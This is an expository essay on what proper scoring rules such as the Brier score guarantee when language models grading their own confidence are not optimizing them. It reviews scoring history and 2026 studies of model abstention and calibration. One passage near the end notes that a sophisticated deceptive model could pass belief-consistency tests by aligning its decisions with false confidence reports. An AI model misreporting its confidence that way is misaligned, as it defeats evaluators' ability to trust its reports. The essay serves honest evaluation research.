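# What a Proper Scoring Rule Guarantees When the Scored Model Is Not Optimizing It

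## What does it mean for a scoring rule to be proper?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain gets one grade if it rains and another if it stays dry. Meteorologists devised such rules to check weather forecasts, and economists later used them to get people to disclose what they believe. More recently, researchers have applied them to the confidence language models express in their answers. Most users of scoring rules prefer ones that are *proper*. Roughly speaking, under a proper rule a forecaster can't expect to score better by stating a probability other than the right one. "Right" can mean two things, and the difference matters a lot for language models.

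*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well 15 language models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. It grades them with the Brier score, which it describes as "a proper scoring rule that incentivises truthful probability reporting". But the test used finished commercial models without training them on the score, and the instructions attached to each question never mention it. It is hard to see how the score could have given these models an incentive to answer more honestly. If it did not, it is unclear why it matters that the score is proper.

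### Collecting and grading a model's confidence

A language model's *verbalized confidence* is the probability it states, in words or digits, that its own answer is correct. Researchers can sometimes compute a different kind of confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, but companies that sell access to their models often keep those probabilities private. Researchers can ask any model to state its confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that instead shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) up to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

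The grader then codes the outcome as 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not, which requires a definition of "correct". In *FireWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark about the physics of fires, an answer can have many parts, and the confidence refers to all of them together. A report that gets eight of nine parts right earns 8/9 for accuracy, but its outcome is coded as 0 when its confidence is graded.

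The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. An answer given with 70% confidence scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is right and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is wrong. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same answer scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it is right and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it is wrong. Lower is better under both rules. They differ most when a confident answer is wrong. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a confidence of 0.99 in something false scores 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. A confidence of exactly 1 in something false gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

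### Expected scores and the Brier identity

A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, so the theory uses average scores. The *expected score* of a report is the average score it would get if outcomes followed a given probability. If that probability is 70%, a report of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

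A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the probability used to compute the expectation. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. The strict condition excludes useless rules such as one that gives every report a zero, which is proper because no report can beat the correct one.

A score is *improper* if reporting something other than one's actual probability can give a better expected score. The simplest example is the linear score, which is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without the Brier score's square. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that forecasters get the best expected linear score by rounding every probability to 0 or 1, except when it is exactly one half. The expected scores below assume that the answer has a 70% chance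 of being right.

| Reported probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

The first two columns bottom out at 0.70. The last keeps falling.

For the Brier score the general proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability that the answer is right and p the reported probability. The expected score is

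q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term, q(1 − q), does not contain p, so the report cannot change it. The second term is a square that is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The second term is also the *excess score*, the amount by which a report's expected score is worse than that of the true probability. Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 gives an excess score of 0.2² = 0.04, the difference between 0.25 and 0.21 in the table. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the same identity with the signs reversed, as a reward, and drops the first term when the task is to find the best report. Dropping it is legitimate for that task, but a score published as a grade still includes it.

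### Whose probability?

The algebra works for any q between 0 and 1, wherever q comes from. But q has two natural sources, and the definition means something quite different for each.

On one reading, q is the forecaster's own belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) introduces the idea with a tournament in which a rational agent issues a forecast and receives a penalty. The agent picks the forecast that it expects to bring the smallest penalty, so to learn what the agent believes, the organizer needs a rule under which reporting that belief is the best choice. Jolliffe and Stephenson are emphatic about this reading and consider it misleading to call q the "true probability", because different forecasters can hold different values of q for the same event. On this reading, properness is a claim about incentives. Economists call such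 a rule *incentive compatible*, meaning that someone who wants the best expected score does best by reporting truthfully.

On the other reading, q is the frequency with which things really happen. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, call a rule proper if the expected score is best when the forecaster chooses "the true density" (the real distribution of outcomes). *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models, likewise puts the minimum of the Brier score at the true conditional probability of being correct. This is a claim about measurement. The real frequency gets the best average score of any number that could be attached to a set of answers, however the numbers were produced and whether or not anybody was trying to score well.

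A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers usually measure frequency over all the answers that a model gave with the same confidence. If p is that confidence and q is the share of those answers that were right, the group's average Brier score is exactly q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A model has good *calibration* when p and q agree in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often report the *expected calibration error* (ECE) alongside the Brier score. To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, but a different number of bins can give a different ECE for the same answers.

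The two readings of q differ whenever a forecaster is sincerely mistaken. Suppose someone believes that each of a hundred answers has a 90% chance of being right, and seventy turn out right. Given that belief, reporting 0.9 has a better expected score (0.09) than reporting 0.7 (0.13), so the honest report is the sensible one. But with seventy answers right, reporting 0.9 scores 0.25 on average, and reporting 0.7 would have scored 0.21. A colleague with the same belief who reported 0.7 out of caution would have been less honest but scored better.

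The rule worked as it should in this case. It gave an honest person no reason to lie, and 0.9 correctly received a bad score because it described what happened poorly. But the case shows that a Brier score, good or bad, is not evidence of whether a forecaster was honest.

Writers easily conflate the readings. The Alignment Forum entry *Scoring Rules* first states that a forecaster gets the best expected logarithmic score with a distribution "equal to the data-generating distribution". The next sentence concludes that the score "therefore" gives forecasters an incentive to report their true belief. This conclusion assumes that the forecaster has a belief, treats it as the best available guess about the data, and wants a good score more than anything that conflicts with getting one. The phrase "incentivises truthful probability reporting" depends on the same assumption, which is so ordinary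 for a person in a forecasting tournament that it goes unstated, but is substantial for a language model answering a benchmark question.

### From the Weather Bureau to the statisticians

Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to address a problem with incentives. Grading tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the grade than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

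Brier's demonstration, however, used frequencies, with rain on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who had to give the same probability every time would do best with 0.3, which scores 0.42, while 0.2 scores 0.44. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Halved, they match the identity above, with 0.21 for the forecast of 0.3 and 0.21 plus an excess of 0.01 for the forecast of 0.2.

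Brier also compared 85 real forecasts with the weather that followed. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. He suggested that the forecasters adjust their scale. For language models, the same remedy is called *recalibration*, a fixed adjustment to a model's stated confidences after training.

Two years later, the statistician I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) as a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and connected it with information theory. Sources differ on who deserves credit for the general idea. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to Good, and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement,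 in 1956.

Hedging became a practical matter in 1965. That year, as Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, the Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official product across the United States. Two years later, Murphy and Edward Epstein published a note on hedging, by which they meant reporting a probability other than one's own in order to score better. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of avoiding commitment, under which any forecast of 60% might count. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, give the example of a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% and issues 20%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.34, given the forecaster's own belief.

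In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe quotes two maxims from Murphy and Epstein's note that seem to contradict each other. The first is that a meteorologist should not hedge, because the probabilities should express true beliefs. The second is that a meteorologist whose forecasts are scored "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'" to get the best possible result. Jolliffe finds both plausible and reconciles them by restricting the choice of score. If the score is proper, a forecaster who wants to be honest and one who wants the best score will issue the same probability. But the second maxim assumes that the forecaster is trying to get the best score.

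In 1971 Leonard Savage made proper rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, the view that probabilities are degrees of a person's belief. He also described what all such rules have in common, which a graph can show for yes-or-no events. The expected Brier score of a truthful report, q(1 − q), forms a dome when plotted against q. The expected score of any fixed report p is a straight line that touches the dome at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. So for every q, the truthful report has the lowest expected score. Any other strictly dome-shaped curve gives another strictly proper rule by the same construction, so there are infinitely many such rules, including the logarithmic score.

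Statisticians were already using scoring rules for two purposes when Gneiting and Raftery surveyed the field, and the survey separates them. In *elicitation*, a rule is meant to encourage an assessor to be careful and honest. In *evaluation*, it measures the quality of existing forecasts. The first version of the survey (2004) mentions measuring quality and rewarding assessors under evaluation. The 2005 revision adds ranking competing forecast procedures, which is what a benchmark has to do. Yet benchmark papers usually justify properness with the argument from elicitation.

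### Three possible optimizers

The argument from incentives applies to a language model only if someone or something is acting to lower the score, and there are three candidates.

One possible optimizer is the model itself, while it answers. A researcher can describe the scoring rule in the prompt, or give a confidence level above which the rule makes answering better than abstaining (a *stated threshold*). A capable model could then, in principle, work out which response has the best expected score. Even if the prompt only asks for a probability, the model might infer that a grader will apply something like the Brier score. Experiments are needed to determine whether models act on any of this.

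The training process can also optimize the score. Developers can adjust a model's parameters to lower its average Brier or logarithmic score on training examples. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a model trained like this is "directly incentivized" to produce calibrated probabilities. The wording is loose, but the training does push the model's reported probabilities toward the frequency of correct answers in the training data. Ordinary pretraining also minimizes a logarithmic score, but for predictions of the next fragment of text. The digits "75" score well there if a writer would probably have put them in that spot, whether or not 75% of such answers are correct.

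A developer can also lower the score by choosing which model to release. It can compare several versions and ship the one with the lowest score, or recalibrate the model's confidences before release. The developer doesn't need an opinion about any single question to do this, only a reason to want a lower score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan to provide that reason with a public leaderboard for newly released models.

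## Do language models respond to a scoring rule as a rational forecaster would?

Economists and meteorologists made the argument from incentives about people. It assumes that the forecaster knows the rule and wants a better score more than anything that conflicts with it, such as sounding confident. It also assumes that the forecaster has a belief about the event, or something that functions as one, and uses it to choose the report with the best expected score. If any of these assumptions fails, the algebra of expected scores still holds, but it no longer predicts what the forecaster will report.

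An ordinary benchmark prompt doesn't establish whether a model responds to the scoring rule as a rational forecaster would. The instructions in *ConfidenceBench* never mention the score, so a model can only guess at the rule and is given no reason to care about scoring well. Rewording the question can't settle whether the model has anything like a belief or would act on one, because that depends on the model.

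Researchers can state the rule in the prompt, but giving the model a motive is harder. Economists pay their subjects, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that it is difficult to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulated task, and that attributing any particular goal to it is a strong assumption. So if an experiment announces a rule and the model's behavior does not change as the theory predicts, any of several assumptions could be wrong.

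### Choices that test the rule

Most of these experiments ask the model for a choice instead of a number. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that grading that gives abstentions no credit leads developers to build models that guess. They proposed replacing it with a template in which the prompt includes a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t. An answer with probability q of being right earns q on average, so a rational model answers exactly when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, it would abstain if its answer had a 60% chance of being right, because answering would earn 0.60 on average and "I don't know" would earn 0.75.

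Other researchers express the same choice with a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. Answering has an expected score of q − (1 − q)λ, which is positive when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 to 75%, and 9 to 90%.

The Brier score is built out of choices like these. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result to make the connection. Suppose that for every threshold τ between 0 and 1, someone has to bet that an event will happen or that it won't. The penalty is τ for wrongly betting that it will and 1 − τ for wrongly betting that it won't. A person who acts on a probability p bets that it will happen at every threshold below p and that it won't at every threshold above p. If it doesn't happen,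 the total penalty is the integral of τ from 0 to p, which is p²/2. If it does happen, the total penalty is the integral of 1 − τ from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2. Doubling these gives the Brier score. Reporting a probability under the Brier score therefore amounts to placing all of the bets at once, and an experiment with a stated threshold tests one of them.

### Small open models

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave Kalai's rule to twelve small models, which were checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four open model families, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each received 500 short factual questions with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon also repeated every condition with an added line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain".

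At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, it raised abstention from 4% to 54%. The threshold had little effect. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more questions when wrong answers were penalized relatively more heavily.

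A flat abstention rate could reflect low confidence, since a forecaster who thinks every answer has less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all three thresholds. This explanation fits one model, the final version of OLMo 3, quite well. With the added line, it abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and when Moon made it answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time.

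But modesty can't explain the rest of the data. If a model's beliefs stay fixed, its abstention rate cannot fall as the threshold rises, yet without the added line abstention did fall. Such a model also cannot decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Across five thresholds, the twelve checkpoints did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. Moon acknowledges that random variation could explain some of these reversals, and that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs. Four other open models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the added line, so their abstention rates also had plenty of room to rise, but they rose by at most 3.4 points.

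Moon tested whether the models understood the rule but lacked a probability to compare with the threshold. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, gave the probability that this answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means that the model ignores the threshold and 1 means that it switches between answering and abstaining exactly where it should, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. Lacking a usable probability therefore doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, although Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seemed to give their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the number in the prompt.

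Two larger models did use the supplied probability to some degree. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 on the same scale, and Phi-4, also a 14-billion-parameter model, reached 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to abstain from their own answers, with no probability supplied, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

Moon also tried to train the behavior into OLMo 3, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model responded erratically, answering 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that the training had not included. A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. But when Moon added a sentence asking for a short reply, the share answered at 0.75 rose from 5% to 93%.

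### Announced penalties and rewards

Cheaper commercial models show a similar pattern. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* covers ten models, including GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. The prompt included a penalty for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100, and asked for either an answer with a confidence level or an abstention. Some questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, and these models got most of them wrong. The abstention rate stayed close to zero whatever the penalty.

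GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence on this test was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, an answer with a 67% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.67 − 3.30 = −2.63, while abstaining scores 0. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini made the choice with the higher expected value, given its stated confidence, only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

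Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. A rational forecaster's confidence wouldn't change, because the size of the penalty for a wrong answer is not evidence about whether the answer is wrong. The paper's abstract presents the stable confidence as another failure to take the penalty into account, but its appendix calls it desirable for this reason. Of the two results, only the flat abstention rate is evidence that the models don't respond rationally to the penalty.

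The experimenters then applied the thresholds themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. This raised all ten models' scores. GPT-5 mini's average score, scaled to make different penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Its stated confidence evidently contained useful information that the model had not used when deciding whether to answer. Still, all ten models scored below zero, the score of a model that always abstains. They were so overconfident that even a perfectly rational use of their stated confidence would have lost points.

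In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Their main experiment used 14,267 factual questions. They call the model GPT-5 mini but identify it in an appendix as "openai/gpt-5.5", so its size is uncertain. A correct answer scored 1 point and a wrong answer scored −1. If "I don't know" scores g points and an answer has probability q of being correct, answering has the higher expected score when 2q − 1 is greater than g, so the threshold for q is (1 + g)/2.

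| Announced reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for a rational model | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward to 0.8 reduced it by only another 4 points. The model seems to have responded to the presence of a reward, but hardly at all to its size. Adding five general principles about truthfulness and humility to the prompt had more effect than increasing the reward. At a reward of 0.4, the principles lowered the share answered from 68.9% to 56.4%.

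With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 means that a rational forecaster would need to be 99.4% confident to answer, up from 70%. But the model still gave 91% of the correct answers it was capable of giving, compared with 90% before. In another test, "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, so a rational forecaster would never answer. Yet the model gave about two thirds of the correct answers it was capable of giving, though the wide margin of error on this test suggests a small sample.

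### Frontier models

Frontier models, the strongest models from the leading companies, look somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues tried their template on four of them. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, which Moon's small checkpoints did not do, but that all four scored worse than a model that always abstains at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

The scores don't establish that these models misapplied the rule. A model that always abstains scores exactly t, and a model that answers some questions scores less than t if and only if its answers are right less often than t. So at a threshold of 0.75, the answers that each frontier model chose to give were right less than 75% of the time. This could happen because the model ignored the threshold on many questions, or because it followed the threshold perfectly but was overconfident. A model that sincerely puts its chance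 at 95%, on questions where it is right 60% of the time, should answer at both thresholds and will lose points at both. Only the increase in abstention bears directly on whether the models respond to the rule, and it suggests that they do to some extent.

Moon cites two other studies that are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. The models chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself, or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected values. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also found that large models abstained more as an instructed threshold rose. But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%, which would be justified only if it estimated its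 chance of being right at below 10% on each of those questions.

The best results come from Sun and colleagues, who removed most of the task's difficulty. Their prompts contained a table of past cases, each with some features and a yes-or-no outcome, and asked about a new case. The models could work out the probability from the table without outside knowledge. In separate conversations, the prompt listed the loss for each kind of error and told the model to choose the label with the lower expected loss.

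With moderate reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action implied by its own stated probability 98.4% of the time, and it chose correctly every time when Sun and colleagues supplied the probability. Without reasoning, these rates fell to 87.0% and 87.7%. Gemini 3 Flash shows the same dependence on reasoning. In a task with three features, its decisions added no measurable loss beyond that caused by errors in its stated probabilities when it reasoned at length, but they added a measurable loss when it reasoned minimally.

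Gemini 3 Flash is also one of the models that kept answering Humanity's Last Exam under heavy penalties. The difference probably comes from the task. Sun and colleagues gave models only a decision to make about someone else's data, and stated the goal explicitly. On a benchmark question, a model has to solve a problem and then judge its own solution, and models strongly tend to answer questions. Recent models seem able to calculate expected value, at least when they reason, but it remains doubtful whether they apply that calculation to their own answers, especially when nobody asks them to.

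### Is there a belief to report?

The incentive argument also assumes that the forecaster has a belief, and it is not obvious what would count as a language model's belief. The probability a model states might be unrelated to anything else it does. Yamin and colleagues propose looking for a belief in the model's decisions. They tested four model settings on descriptions of patients from four medical tasks, concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decisions, it should pass two tests.

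The *sufficiency test* checks whether a model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients a 60% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in fifty and rules it out in the other fifty. If "60%" reflects everything the model gathered about each patient's chances, both groups should have the disease equally often. If the diagnosed patients have it more often, the decisions used information missing from the stated probability.

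The *monotonicity test* checks whether a model's decisions move with the stated probability that the patient is ill. As that probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues do not assume how heavily a model weighs a missed diagnosis or a false alarm. They check whether any set of values would put the shifts in the right order, and a model fails only if none does.

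All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues measured how much the error in predicting a patient's condition falls when the prediction uses the model's decision as well as its stated probability. The models did better on monotonicity. Their choices clearly moved in the right order in nine combinations, were consistent with a weaker version of monotonicity in six, and violated monotonicity in one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

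| Model | Fall in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks with clear monotonicity | Variation between repeated reports | Difference when the prompt announces squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4, with 1 violation | 0.10 | 0.22 |

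The first column averages over the four tasks, and the margin of error includes zero for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1. So the stronger models' stated probabilities leave out some, but not much, of what guides their decisions, while Llama 4 Scout's leave out considerably more.

Passing both tests would show that a model's behavior is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent who believes what it reports, but it would not prove that the model believes its own reports. The sufficiency test alone is easy to pass. A machine that picks its actions and probabilities at random will pass it, because its actions contain no information about the patient.

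The last two columns of the table come closest to testing the claim "incentivises truthful probability reporting". Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability again, adding a notice that they would grade the answer by squared error, which is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the reports with and without the notice differed no more than one would expect from repeating the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed much more, but the published figure gives only the size of the change, not its direction, so we can't tell from it whether they became more accurate.

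A forecaster who already reports a sincere belief has no reason to change the report on learning that the rule is proper, so the stability of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 doesn't prove that they ignored the notice. A model unaffected by scoring rules would also keep its report the same. This experiment can't distinguish the two cases, and no experiment that announces only proper rules could easily do so.

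An improper rule would distinguish a model that responds to incentives from one that reports its belief regardless or ignores the rule. The linear score, for example, rewards forecasters for rounding to 0 or 1, so when the prompt announces that rule, only the model that responds to incentives should push its probabilities to the extremes. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt that announces the linear score, under the name "absolute loss", but their table of prompt comparisons covers only squared error.

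### Beliefs inferred from decisions

Sun and colleagues compare stated beliefs with decisions more directly. They asked models for decisions at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, setting the penalties for errors so that a rational model should choose "positive" whenever its probability exceeds the threshold. If a model chooses "positive" up to 0.6 and "negative" from 0.7 onward, it acts as if its probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The probability it states in a separate conversation should fall in the same range.

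This works only if the decisions switch once. If a model outputs "positive" at 0.3, "negative" at 0.4 and "positive" again at 0.5, its decisions don't fit any single probability. Sun and colleagues report that some models kept the nine decisions in a consistent order far more often than others.

| Model and reasoning setting | No features in the data | Five features in the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% |
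| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71% | 45% |

When the decisions implied a single probability, it matched the stated one fairly closely for the first three settings in the table and less well for the others. Strong models that reason before replying therefore seem to have something that works as a belief, at least in tidy problems of this kind. Weaker models, and the same strong models without reasoning, may often have no single probability for the stated one to match.

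These results don't show that the scoring rule had any influence. The prompts for stated beliefs gave the formula for a quadratic score and said that reporting one's true subjective probability gives the best expected score. Sun and colleagues used this wording for every stated belief in the comparison, and the models might have reported the same numbers without it.

### People and proper rules

People meet the standard of a rational forecaster only in theory, so it would be unfair to hold models to it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested the binarized scoring rule, one of the most respected methods in experimental economics. Under this rule, a better quadratic score gives a participant a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Unlike the ordinary quadratic payment, it rewards truthful reports even from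 people who dislike risk. The experimenters could recognize many false reports because they had told participants the objective chances of some events.

Explaining the incentives made false reports more common, and the errors were systematic, with reports moving toward the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the sets of prize chances that the rule offers, most failed to pick the one that was best for them. Participants knew the rule, were shown a probability and had money at stake, yet the rule's mathematical property did not ensure truthful reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that a rule should be incentive compatible in practice as well as in theory, and that only experiments can establish this.

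The same standard seems right for language models. Telling a model that a score is proper might clarify the task, do nothing, or distort the answers. Llama 4 Scout's large changes under the squared-error notice show that adding such a statement isn't always harmless. Benchmark designers who want to claim an incentive effect could run their questions with and without the rule, and preferably with an improper rule too.

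### Honesty and accuracy

A forecaster is honest if its report matches its belief, and accurate if its report matches what happens. The Brier score uses only the report and the outcome, so it can measure only accuracy. The incentive argument is supposed to connect accuracy to honesty. If that argument fails, or nobody has checked it, the score is not evidence of honesty or dishonesty.

A model can get a better score simply by stating less extreme confidences. In another experiment, Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 to state confidences closer to an estimate of their chance of being right. Two of them learned to say 29% for about 99% of their answers. Average Brier scores improved by 0.30, because the original model had claimed near certainty almost every time and was often wrong. But a confidence that hardly ever changes gives almost no information about any particular answer. The original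 model did have such information. When Moon asked it whether a given answer was true, the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the trained confidences did.

A bad score is just as ambiguous. On Humanity's Last Exam under high penalties, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 it would have received by saying 50% every time. The same score could result from sincere overconfidence or, in principle, from deliberate misrepresentation. It could also result from influences unrelated to the score, such as imitation of people who sound sure of themselves when answering exam questions, or training that rewarded a confident tone.

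Evidence about honesty must come from something other than the outcomes, such as a comparison of the model's reports with its decisions. The sufficiency test can show that a report leaves out something the model uses, but an incomplete report isn't necessarily deceptive. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass both of their tests by making its decisions fit its false reports.

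Even after they recalibrated the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, the models' decisions still contained information that the probabilities lacked. This is unsurprising, because a fixed adjustment gives the same new number to every case that had the same old one. If a model gives two patients each a 60% probability of illness but treats only one of them as ill, recalibration may change both probabilities to 45%. The two patients would still have the same probability, even though the change can improve the Brier score a good deal.

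## What does a proper score guarantee when nobody is trying to optimize it?

A score can be useful even if it changes nobody's behavior. For example, it is worth checking a thermometer's reading against the real temperature, even though the thermometer doesn't respond to the result. Benchmark designers might likewise have good reason to use a proper scoring rule when a language model isn't optimizing it, but the reason can't be that the rule encourages honesty.

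Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, offer a reason of this kind. They were writing for meteorologists, who have to grade computer simulations as well as people. They accept that proper scores may have good side effects on forecasters, but their argument doesn't depend on those effects, on how a forecast was produced, or on how sophisticated the method was.

### The argument from consistency

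A forecast q assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Before the outcome is known, we can use these probabilities to compute the expected score of q and of any rival forecast p.

The next premise is that if outcomes follow q, a measure of forecast quality should not rate p above q. Bröcker and Smith treat this as common sense, and it is hard to dispute. If it rains on 70% of days of a certain kind, no number describes the chance of rain on those days better than 70%.

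An improper score violates this premise because, for some q, it gives another forecast p a better expected score even when outcomes follow q exactly. Bröcker and Smith therefore conclude that only proper scores are "internally consistent". The phrase fits because the test checks the score's ranking of q against what q itself implies, without using an outside standard.

Conversely, if we take the probabilities from p, we expect q to do worse under a proper score. So two forecasters who disagree about the weather can each expect to beat the other without any fault in the score, and only the observed weather can settle their disagreement.

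Bröcker and Smith don't assume that outcomes have a "true" probability distribution. The temperature at Heathrow on a particular day occurs only once, and philosophers disagree about whether such an event has a true probability. Bröcker and Smith don't need to think of a forecast's quality as its distance from the truth, though they admit the idea is tempting. Whether a score is proper depends only on its formula, so anyone can check it before collecting data.

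Consistency is a reason to reject improper scores, but it doesn't explain why a good Brier score is worth having. Some consistent scores are nearly useless. One of Bröcker and Smith's examples grades a temperature forecast only by the squared error of its mean. This score is proper, but a forecast that rules out every temperature that could occur would do as well as the correct forecast if the two had the same mean.

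Bröcker and Smith's proof compares a forecast q with its rivals only assuming that outcomes follow q. When two forecasts are both wrong, different proper scores can rank them differently, so Bröcker and Smith also overstate their result when they say that a proper score always favors the more accurate forecast.

### Real frequencies

Unlike a single day's weather, a benchmark has a large set of answers with a known share of correct ones, so the argument can be made with real frequencies. Waghmare and Ziegel state this version as a theorem. A scoring rule is proper if and only if, in every population of cases, the best average score goes to reports that match the real probability of the outcome given what distinguishes each case from the others.

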